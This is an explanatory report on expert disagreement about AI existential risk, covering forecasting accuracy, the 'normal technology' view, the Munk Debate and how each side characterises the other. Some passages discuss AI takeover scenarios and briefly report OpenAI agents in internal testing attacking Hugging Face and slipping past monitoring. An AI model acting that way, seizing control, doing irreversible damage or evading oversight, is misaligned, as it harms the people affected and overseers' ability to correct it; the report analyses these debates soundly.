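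Both groups had underestimated AI progress. On four tests of AI, superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, and specialists 24.6%. Superforecasters had put the chance of a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 at 2.3%, and specialists at 8.6%. The specialists were also more worried about AI risk, so their better forecasts seem to support their view.

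But the specialists did worse on green technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters expected $4.50. It actually cost $7.50. Both groups were far too optimistic about capturing carbon dioxide from the air, the specialists more so. Perhaps the specialists had no special insight into AI and simply expected faster change in general, which would explain both their better forecasts on AI and their worse ones on hydrogen.

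Across all 38 questions, specialists and superforecasters were about equally accurate. The typical member of each group did no better than forecasts made by simply assuming that nothing would change or that current trends would continue. The institute found almost no correlation between people's accuracy and their estimates of long-term risk.

That doesn't prove that forecasting skill is useless here. There were only 38 questions, and a score based partly on predicting the price of hydrogen may be a poor measure of how well anyone understands superintelligence. The next large set of answers is due in 2030. One question is whether Bostrom will have said by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and specialists 9%.

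### Engineering and philosophy

The machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt had described a similar division before ChatGPT came out. *More Is Different for AI* (Steinhardt, 2022) contrasts two ways of thinking about danger from future systems. People who take the "Engineering" approach look at what goes wrong with machines today and ask which problems will get worse. Those who take the "Philosophy" approach imagine a very advanced machine and reason about what it would do, even if nothing like it exists.

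An engineer and a philosopher may both worry about badly chosen objectives, the engineer because of what Facebook's recommendation system did and the philosopher because of Bostrom's arguments. They differ on how bad the problem could get and what to do about it. In Steinhardt's experience, committed engineers find the philosophers confused and ungrounded, and committed philosophers think most engineering work has little to do with long-term safety.

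Steinhardt came to the question as an engineer and decided that the engineers' method, extrapolating from past trends, undermined itself. In a follow-up post, *Future ML Systems Will Be Qualitatively Different*, he points out that AI has repeatedly gained new abilities when developers made systems bigger or trained them for longer. GPT-3, for example, could learn a task from a few examples in its prompt, though nobody had trained it to. Steinhardt lists four such shifts, in about 1995, 2015, 2020 and 2021, though he admits that the list may be biased towards recent events. He argues that engineers who extrapolate from these shifts should expect other trends to break more often. When a commenter objected that he had no evidence of philosophers predicting the shifts any better, Steinhardt replied that he wasn't claiming they had. He thought most researchers gave philosophy about 5% of the weight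 and that something like half would be better. He also thought philosophers undervalued experiments, whose results often turn out to apply to later systems.

Among Rosenberg's forecasters, the sceptics mostly distrusted theoretical arguments and said that demonstrations of dangerous abilities would make them more worried, while the concerned group gave more weight to reasoning with several steps. LeCun and Hinton fit this contrast less well. LeCun sounds like an engineer when he answers Russell's thought experiment by proposing to fit brakes, but he also reasons from first principles about machines nobody has built, and he used a formula to argue that LLMs were doomed while their measured performance kept improving. Hinton, who is far more worried, bases part of his case on what GPT-4 could do.

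### What a non-expert can infer

Philosophers have long debated how to respond when equally qualified people disagree. One of them, Alvin Goldman, suggested in 2001 that a layperson choosing between experts can look at their arguments, their interests, their track records, how many other experts agree with them, and what independent judges think of their competence.

Several of these are little help here. The three Turing laureates have about the same credentials, and other researchers are divided. Both sides have an interest in their own view, since LeCun's company sells an alternative to LLMs and many safety researchers depend on donors who are worried about AI. The tournament's results don't favour either side's record. That leaves the arguments, and a non-expert can follow them further than the mathematics of neural networks might suggest. Following the dispute over the coffee robot,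 for instance, requires only simple arithmetic.

Someone who still can't decide might give both sides equal weight, which can be done in more than one way. The average of Rosenberg's two final medians, 20% and 0.12%, is about 10%. Many forecasters prefer to multiply the two odds and take the square root, which gives a probability of about 1.7%. These results differ about sixfold, so neither deserves much confidence.

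Wide disagreement counts against the most extreme estimates. If a non-expert thinks there is even a 10% chance that the concerned group's 20% is right, their estimate should be at least 2%. To get down to LeCun's 0.01%, they would have to put that chance below 1 in 2,000, and to get up to Yampolskiy's 99.9%, they would have to give the sceptics less than about a 1 in 1,000 chance of being right. The estimates refer to slightly different events, but the differences are too small to change the conclusion. LeCun might reasonably trust his own reasoning that much because he has spent decades on the subject, but a reader relying on him can't reasonably be that confident.

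This reasoning can be abused, because any group could raise everyone else's estimate by announcing a frightening number. A group's estimate should therefore count only to the extent that there is reason to trust the group. It is unclear who counts as an expert, and people who are already worried may be more likely to choose safety work. These doubts justify discounting the concerned group's figure heavily, but not treating it as almost certainly wrong, especially since the doubt about expertise applies equally to LeCun.

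People who give low estimates can still take the risk seriously. One sceptic in Rosenberg's study wrote that "a 1% risk is a high risk", and another thought a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity called for the same policies as a 25% chance. A non-expert who hears that experts disagree by a factor of more than 100 could easily assume that one side wants action and the other sees nothing to worry about.

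It also helps to ask experts what would change their minds, and to be wary of any who can't think of anything. The participants in Rosenberg's study wrote down their answers, so in 2030 anyone can check whether they changed their estimates as they said they would.

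## How each side describes the other

Outside such studies, people who argue about AI risk rarely say what would change their minds. They more often describe their opponents as "doomers" or "accelerationists", as members of a cult, or as people with something to sell.

A "doomer" is someone who expects AI to destroy humanity, though critics also use the word for anyone who takes the possibility seriously. An "accelerationist" wants AI to develop faster. Some enthusiasts call themselves accelerationists, but few people call themselves doomers.

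### Probability, timing and policy

A view of AI risk has at least three parts: how likely a catastrophe is, when AI capable of causing one might arrive, and what governments should do about it. The two labels suggest only a single scale from fear to enthusiasm. The table compares LeCun, Bengio and Yudkowsky with three other well-known commentators. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, has criticised LLMs for years. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are computer scientists at Princeton who write together.

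| Person | Chance of catastrophe | Arrival of very powerful AI | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | Near certain if anyone builds superintelligence with present methods | Gives no date | International ban on building it |
| Bengio | About 20% (2023) | 50% chance of human-level AI within a decade (2023) | Stop developing ever more capable AI while researchers work on a safe kind |
| Marcus | Extinction very unlikely, other serious harm likely | Eventually, but not soon | Strong regulation |
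| Narayanan and Kapoor | Think such estimates too unreliable to guide policy | Large effects spread over decades | Make society resilient, with few limits on building AI |
| LeCun | Under 0.01% | Possibly within a decade, probably longer | Regulate products, leave research and open models free |

LeCun and Bengio have given overlapping dates for human-level AI, but Bengio's estimate of the danger is more than 2,000 times LeCun's. Marcus shares LeCun's low opinion of LLMs, yet he signed the 2023 letter asking for a six-month pause, which LeCun opposed. LeCun's policy views are closest to those of Narayanan and Kapoor, though unlike him, they don't expect superintelligence.

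People who mix up these three parts can misreport one another. In September 2026, Marcus wrote that Jacob Coxon was exaggerating what AI was likely to do soon, but called Coxon's first-hand account of how people think inside two leading laboratories "plausible". Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* took this to mean that Coxon's warning was too early but not implausible. Marcus had called the account of the laboratories plausible, not the prediction that everyone could die.

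Some views do not fit on a line between the two sides. The computer scientist Cal Newport argues in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* that Anthropic and OpenAI cannot create superintelligence but can do harm by trying. He sounds both sceptical of the technology and critical of the companies racing to build it.

The psychologist Steven Pinker makes a different distinction, between "AI safety" and "AI doom", in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026). It is useful for people who want ordinary precautions but don't accept predictions of extinction. It fits Bengio badly, though, since he works on safety because he fears a catastrophe.

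### AI as normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) offer an alternative to both labels. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which they consider normal technologies even though both changed the world. They object that utopian and dystopian forecasts both treat AI as "akin to a separate species" (quoted in Berkman Klein Center, 2025).

*AI as Normal Technology* separates three stages that people often treat as one. Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, and then people and organisations change how they work to use them. Narayanan's slides of the same title give LLMs as an example of a method and an AI code editor as an example of a product. Learning to make simple apps with the editor belongs to the third stage, which is usually the slowest. Nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, electricity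 still hardly showed in productivity statistics, because factories had to reorganise their floors and their work to suit electric motors.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect the delay to be longest where mistakes are dangerous. One of their examples is a widely used program meant to warn hospitals of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in its maker's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so some of what it detected was what doctors already suspected. Failures like this give hospitals good reason to adopt AI slowly.

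Slow adoption also gives people time to find faults. Narayanan and Kapoor think an organisation would want to see an AI perform reliably in small matters before letting it make important decisions, so badly chosen goals would usually show up while the machine still had little power. They don't expect a machine to gain power automatically by being capable, since people decide what it may control. A course page at Aalborg University says they conclude that existing institutions are enough to keep people in control.

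LeCun would agree with much of this, including the gradual pace and the value of open models. But he expects machines to surpass people in every domain, while Narayanan and Kapoor think the usual idea of superintelligence is incoherent. For safety, he relies mainly on guardrails inside the machine, whereas they rely mainly on audits, human oversight, and other outside defences that limit the damage when something fails. If somebody deleted the guardrails from an open model, LeCun's design would no longer protect anyone, but a hospital's backups and a bank's fraud checks would still work.

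LeCun also differs from Narayanan and Kapoor over LLMs. His confidence about the present depends on the limits of today's models, whereas they expect slow change even if the models keep improving. One impressive or disappointing model is therefore little evidence for or against their view. They found it strange that interest in their essay surged in 2025 after OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed people, and *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) suggests that readers who came round to their view for that reason may have misunderstood it.

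Critics of *AI as Normal Technology* have mostly attacked its claim that AI will spread slowly. In *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the blogger Scott Alexander argues that people adopt chatbots without waiting for their institutions to approve. A doctor can ask one about a patient on her own phone, however long the hospital takes to buy a system. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens argues that governance and alignment work are urgent, and thinks the original essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true.

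The attack on Hugging Face also reveals a gap in the argument. Slow adoption in hospitals and banks did nothing to prevent it, because OpenAI was still testing the agents internally. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that this was an ordinary security failure at one company, and that Hugging Face survived it. Their case would be much weaker if a machine could do irreversible damage before anybody adopted it.

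In November 2025 they published a joint article with several people behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI overtakes humans within a few years. Both sides agreed that AI will remain a normal technology until a machine can do essentially everything people do, and that such a machine would not be normal if it arrived soon. They disagreed mostly about whether it would arrive soon, which the contrast between "normal" and "abnormal" hardly conveys.

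The word "normal" can also mislead politicians into thinking that AI needs no new laws. According to a legal scholar's review in Jotwell, Narayanan and Kapoor's argument doesn't extend to laws about harms that AI already causes, such as deepfakes and lost jobs.

### Whether talk of extinction diverts attention

Many critics think warnings about extinction draw attention away from other harms from AI. A Los Angeles Times commentary, *No, AI bots won’t extinguish humanity on their own* (2026), mentions job losses and the environmental damage from data centres. Philip Ball blames the AI industry for imposing the extinction story on everyone else, in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*. LeCun made a similar argument in October 2023, when he said that a focus on hypothetical dangers was diverting attention from worker exploitation and data theft, according to Tech Newsday's *Meta’s chief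 AI scientist says fear-mongering could do more harm than good* (2023).

Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, anticipated this criticism when the *Statement on AI Risk* came out. He called bias, misinformation and cyberattacks important and urgent risks, and said societies could manage several risks at once.

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the criticism that warnings of existential risk distract people from AI's immediate harms in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). In three online experiments with 10,800 people in total, they showed participants news headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, immediate harms or benefits. People who saw the headlines about catastrophic risks became more concerned about catastrophe, but no less concerned about immediate harms. Participants in general worried much more about immediate harms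 than about catastrophe.

The experiments are good evidence against the idea that fear of extinction simply pushes concern about present harms out of people's minds. But a person can worry about two problems more easily than a legislature can deal with both at once. The experiments measured what people said just after reading headlines, so they can't rule out that extinction risk takes up legislative time, newspaper space or donor money that would otherwise go to present harms.

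Some people who fear extinction do want preventing it to come first. An essay published by the Imagining the Digital Future Center (2026) complains that a survey about resilience in the AI age assumed humans would continue to exist, and argues that all other efforts are meaningless if they don't. That goes too far, since protecting a worker from an unfair algorithm helps that worker whatever happens later. The argument also doesn't account for how likely extinction is, and a government that believed LeCun's estimate of 0.01% could sensibly put most of its effort elsewhere.

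Some critics also say that frightening talk makes AI look more capable than it is, which worsens today's harms. Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn’t Hypothetical. It’s Already Here* (2026) argues that overstating AI's abilities has encouraged its use in war and health care before it is ready. Marcus argues in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity* that people who wanted to slow AI down instead sped it up by convincing investors and the White House that LLMs would soon change the world. He may be right about some investors, but they could also see that millions of people were using the products. Neither piece separates the effect of the warnings from other causes.

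### Marcus on extinction by 2030

Marcus accepts that AI poses serious risks but rejects the prediction that it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He has held roughly this view since at least June 2023, when he described how someone might use AI to cause mayhem in the markets and frame Russia for it, setting off an escalation to nuclear war. He doubted that even this would cause extinction, the Taipei Times (2023) reported.

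Marcus made his fullest recent statement in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026), published the day after Evan Hubinger backed Coxon. He says machines aren't superintelligent, though he presumes they eventually will be, and aren't trying to take over. Even if they were already superintelligent and trying to take over, he argues, someone would still have to explain how they would kill every human being, and he has never seen a sophisticated explanation. He thinks the people giving these warnings know a lot about AI but little about war, although they are in effect predicting one.

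Yudkowsky often answers such requests with a comparison to chess. A beginner can't predict a grandmaster's moves but can predict who will win. The comparison works only if intelligence can decide the contest. In chess, both players start with the same pieces, and the rules guarantee that a king can be trapped. Killing eight billion people spread across the planet takes materials, machines and time as well as intelligence, and a brilliant plan might fail for lack of them.

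Yudkowsky also doesn't picture a war between enemies. In *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?*, Newport quotes him comparing humanity to ants on the site of a future skyscraper, whose builders have nothing against ants. Even an indifferent machine would have to overcome people who fought back, so Marcus's request for an explanation still stands. But Marcus's objection addresses only the killing of everyone, not machines taking permanent control of people who survive.

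### Classifications of scepticism

Roman Yampolskiy, who gives the highest estimate of P(doom) reported above, has tried to catalogue his opponents' arguments. In *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021) he sorted objections into six groups:

- *Priorities:* AGI is too far off, or other problems matter more.
- *Technical:* superintelligence is impossible, or people can turn it off.
- *AI safety:* researchers can't do useful safety work yet.
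- *Ethical:* a smarter being would also be kinder, or would deserve to replace people.
- *Biased:* objections that Yampolskiy puts down to prejudice or self-interest, such as dismissing safety researchers for not being programmers.
- *Miscellaneous:* everything else.

The list is useful because a reply to one kind of objection often doesn't address the others. LeCun's claim that LLMs are a dead end is technical, so evidence about priorities wouldn't answer it. Marcus's complaint about missing explanations doesn't fit neatly into any of the kinds listed.

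Yampolskiy also compares scepticism about AI risk to the denial of established science. This is unfair to most sceptics, because people who deny climate change reject measurements of something already happening, while AI sceptics reject a forecast about machines that don't exist. The comparison assumes that the forecast is sound, which is what the sceptics dispute.

Torben Swoboda and colleagues were more neutral in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025). They reconstructed three objections as carefully as they could so that others could judge them. The objections are that talk of extinction distracts from present harms, that the danger comes from human failings rather than AI, and that people will have many chances to intervene before a disaster. LeCun has made versions of all three.

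The *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes disagreement about loss of control to different expectations of what future systems will be able to do, how they will tend to behave, and how people will deploy them. It does not sort people into camps. This explanation is more helpful than the label "doomer" or Field's two clusters, since someone can agree with LeCun on one of these points and with Bengio on another.

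### Cults, donors and regulatory capture

LeCun also explains his opponents' views by their psychology and their interests. He has called people who prophesy an AI apocalypse "apocalyptic cults", and said that a few radicals funded by "wealthy-yet-terrified donors" had great influence on regulators, according to The Decoder's *AI doomsayers are creating a cult of despair, two leading researchers warn*. François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI puzzles, extended the criticism to both extremes of opinion about AI. He had heard from people who had stopped saving for retirement because they expected AI to kill them, and from others who had stopped because they expected it to make everyone rich soon.

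LeCun mainly criticizes effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited time and money. Many of its members have concluded that preventing an AI catastrophe is one of the best ways to do that. LeCun told Forlini that the movement is "super toxic" and that its followers in AI laboratories suffer from "paranoia". He pointed out that Holden Karnofsky, who is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, co-founded Open Philanthropy, a large funder with ties to the movement. He said her brother Dario was "totally into it" and "completely deluded".

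Such donors do pay for some of the research, including the eight-week study of concerned and sceptical forecasters. But that study reported that the sceptics remained unconvinced, a finding that would not help a donor trying to spread alarm.

LeCun also worries about how warnings of extinction affect the public. In May 2026 he said that a small proportion of high-school students were depressed partly because they had read that AI would cause human extinction (Angelo, 2026, *An AI ‘godfather’ says CEOs hyping job loss are ‘extremely destructive’*). Distress is a good reason to avoid exaggeration, but it isn't evidence that a danger is unreal. Nuclear missiles were a real danger in the 1980s, when many children were terrified of nuclear war.

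LeCun's other explanation is regulatory capture. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that attackers had used its AI in a hacking campaign, and a US senator responded with alarm. Fortune (2025) reported that LeCun told the senator on X, "You're being played by people who want regulatory capture." He thought Anthropic wanted lawmakers to restrict open-source models. Fortune (2026) reported that David Sacks made a similar charge in August 2026, saying that Amodei uses fear to win strict rules that only Anthropic could easily follow.

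Amodei denies being an effective altruist, though he and other Anthropic founders have attended the movement's events, and the company says its employees hold a range of views. He has said that being called a doomer makes him angry, because his father died of a disease that became much more curable a few years later, and he wants AI to speed up such cures. He defends regulation by arguing that AI is moving "too head-spinningly fast", and he opposed a proposal to stop American states from regulating it for ten years.

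Amodei answered the charge about start-ups in October 2025, pointing out that a California law Anthropic had supported exempted companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue. He also said that start-ups are among Anthropic's most important customers. People can check the charge of regulatory capture by looking at who would have to comply with each bill and what it would cost them. If Anthropic's lobbyists wanted a low threshold in 2026, as Sacks says, that would be better evidence for the charge than Amodei's friendships.

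LeCun's explanations for the warnings also partly conflict. In 2023 he accused Amodei and other company heads of "massive corporate lobbying", which suggests they were acting out of self-interest, but by 2026 he was calling Amodei deluded, which suggests Amodei believes what he says. He told Axios that chief executives have a vested interest in making their products sound powerful, but told Forlini that saying AI could kill everyone was "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine". A company head could believe in a danger and also profit from rules against it. But if the warnings are terrible marketing, a wish to sell AI doesn't explain them well.

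### Motives on LeCun's side

LeCun's critics can likewise point to his commercial interests. He spent twelve years at Meta, seven of them as chief AI scientist, according to De Agostini. Meta released open models during those years and stood to lose from laws that restricted them. He is now executive chairman of AMI Labs, so he benefits if investors think LLMs are a dead end.

The order of events weakens part of this explanation. LeCun publicly called LLMs an off-ramp in February 2023, when Meta, his employer, was building them and AMI Labs didn't yet exist. His doubts about LLMs were one of the reasons he left Meta, according to Handelsblatt's *The entire industry is digging the same trench*, so his opinion probably led to the company. His opposition to rules on open models is harder to separate from Meta's interests, although he has maintained it since leaving.

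A motive matters most when people have to take someone's word for something. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that a company's new model is dangerous. If the company's chief executive would warn about 90% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones, a warning should raise the reader's estimate to 90%. If the executive gains from frightening people, and would warn about 90% of dangerous models and 80% of safe ones, the same warning should raise it only to about 53%, so the warning is very weak evidence, though it could still be true.

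When readers can check an argument for themselves, refuting it requires finding a mistake in it, whatever the financial interests of the person making it. The arithmetic behind Russell's coffee robot would be the same if Russell stood to profit from its conclusion. LeCun's shares in AMI Labs likewise don't affect whether engineers could add a penalty for harming people, as he says they could.

Most real cases combine reasoning that readers can follow with evidence they have to take on trust. When OpenAI says that better monitoring would have caught its agents, for example, readers have to trust the company's account of its tests. The company's interest in the matter is a reason to ask for outside access to the evidence, which METR partly got.

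### The Munk Debate

The two sides debated in public on 22 June 2023, at Roy Thomson Hall in Toronto. According to Munk Debates' *Munk Dialogue on AI*, the motion was "AI research and development poses an existential threat". Bengio and the MIT physicist Max Tegmark argued for it, and LeCun and Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, argued against it. The audience voted before and after the debate, and the side that gained votes won.

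Munk Debates' final count, which a commenter copied from its website, was 67% for the motion and 33% against before the debate, and 64% to 36% afterwards. Munk Debates' page *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) records a three-point swing and a win for LeCun and Mitchell. Some accounts give four points, perhaps because of rounding. For instance, a fall from 67.4% to 63.6% is nearly four points, but becomes three if both figures are rounded first.

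The swing is weak evidence of who argued better. Von Wendt (2023), in *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*, reports that the voting system failed at the end of the evening, so the organisers asked people to vote by email. If half of the motion's supporters and 57% of its opponents had replied, the result would have moved from 67–33 to 64–36 without anyone changing their mind. Nearly two-thirds of those who voted afterwards still supported the motion. Beforehand, 92% had said they might change their minds, but apparently few did.

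The motion also gave no date or probability, so someone who put the risk at 1% could reasonably have voted either way. LeCun and Mitchell opposed the motion for different reasons. LeCun thought superintelligence was possible in the foreseeable future but expected people to keep it under control. Mitchell didn't think it was possible in that time and said fear of it distracted from real risks.

Von Wendt, who calls himself "heavily biased" in favour of Bengio and Tegmark, wrote that LeCun didn't seem very familiar with instrumental goals, despite LeCun's 2019 exchange with Russell and Bengio. He also wasn't sure whether LeCun's optimism was sincere or came from his job at Meta. He misreported a view from his own side too, listing Bengio's probability of existential risk as 10% to 50%. Bengio corrected him in the comments, explaining that the range was for the arrival of superhuman AI and came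 from a show of hands he had asked for among researchers at a workshop.
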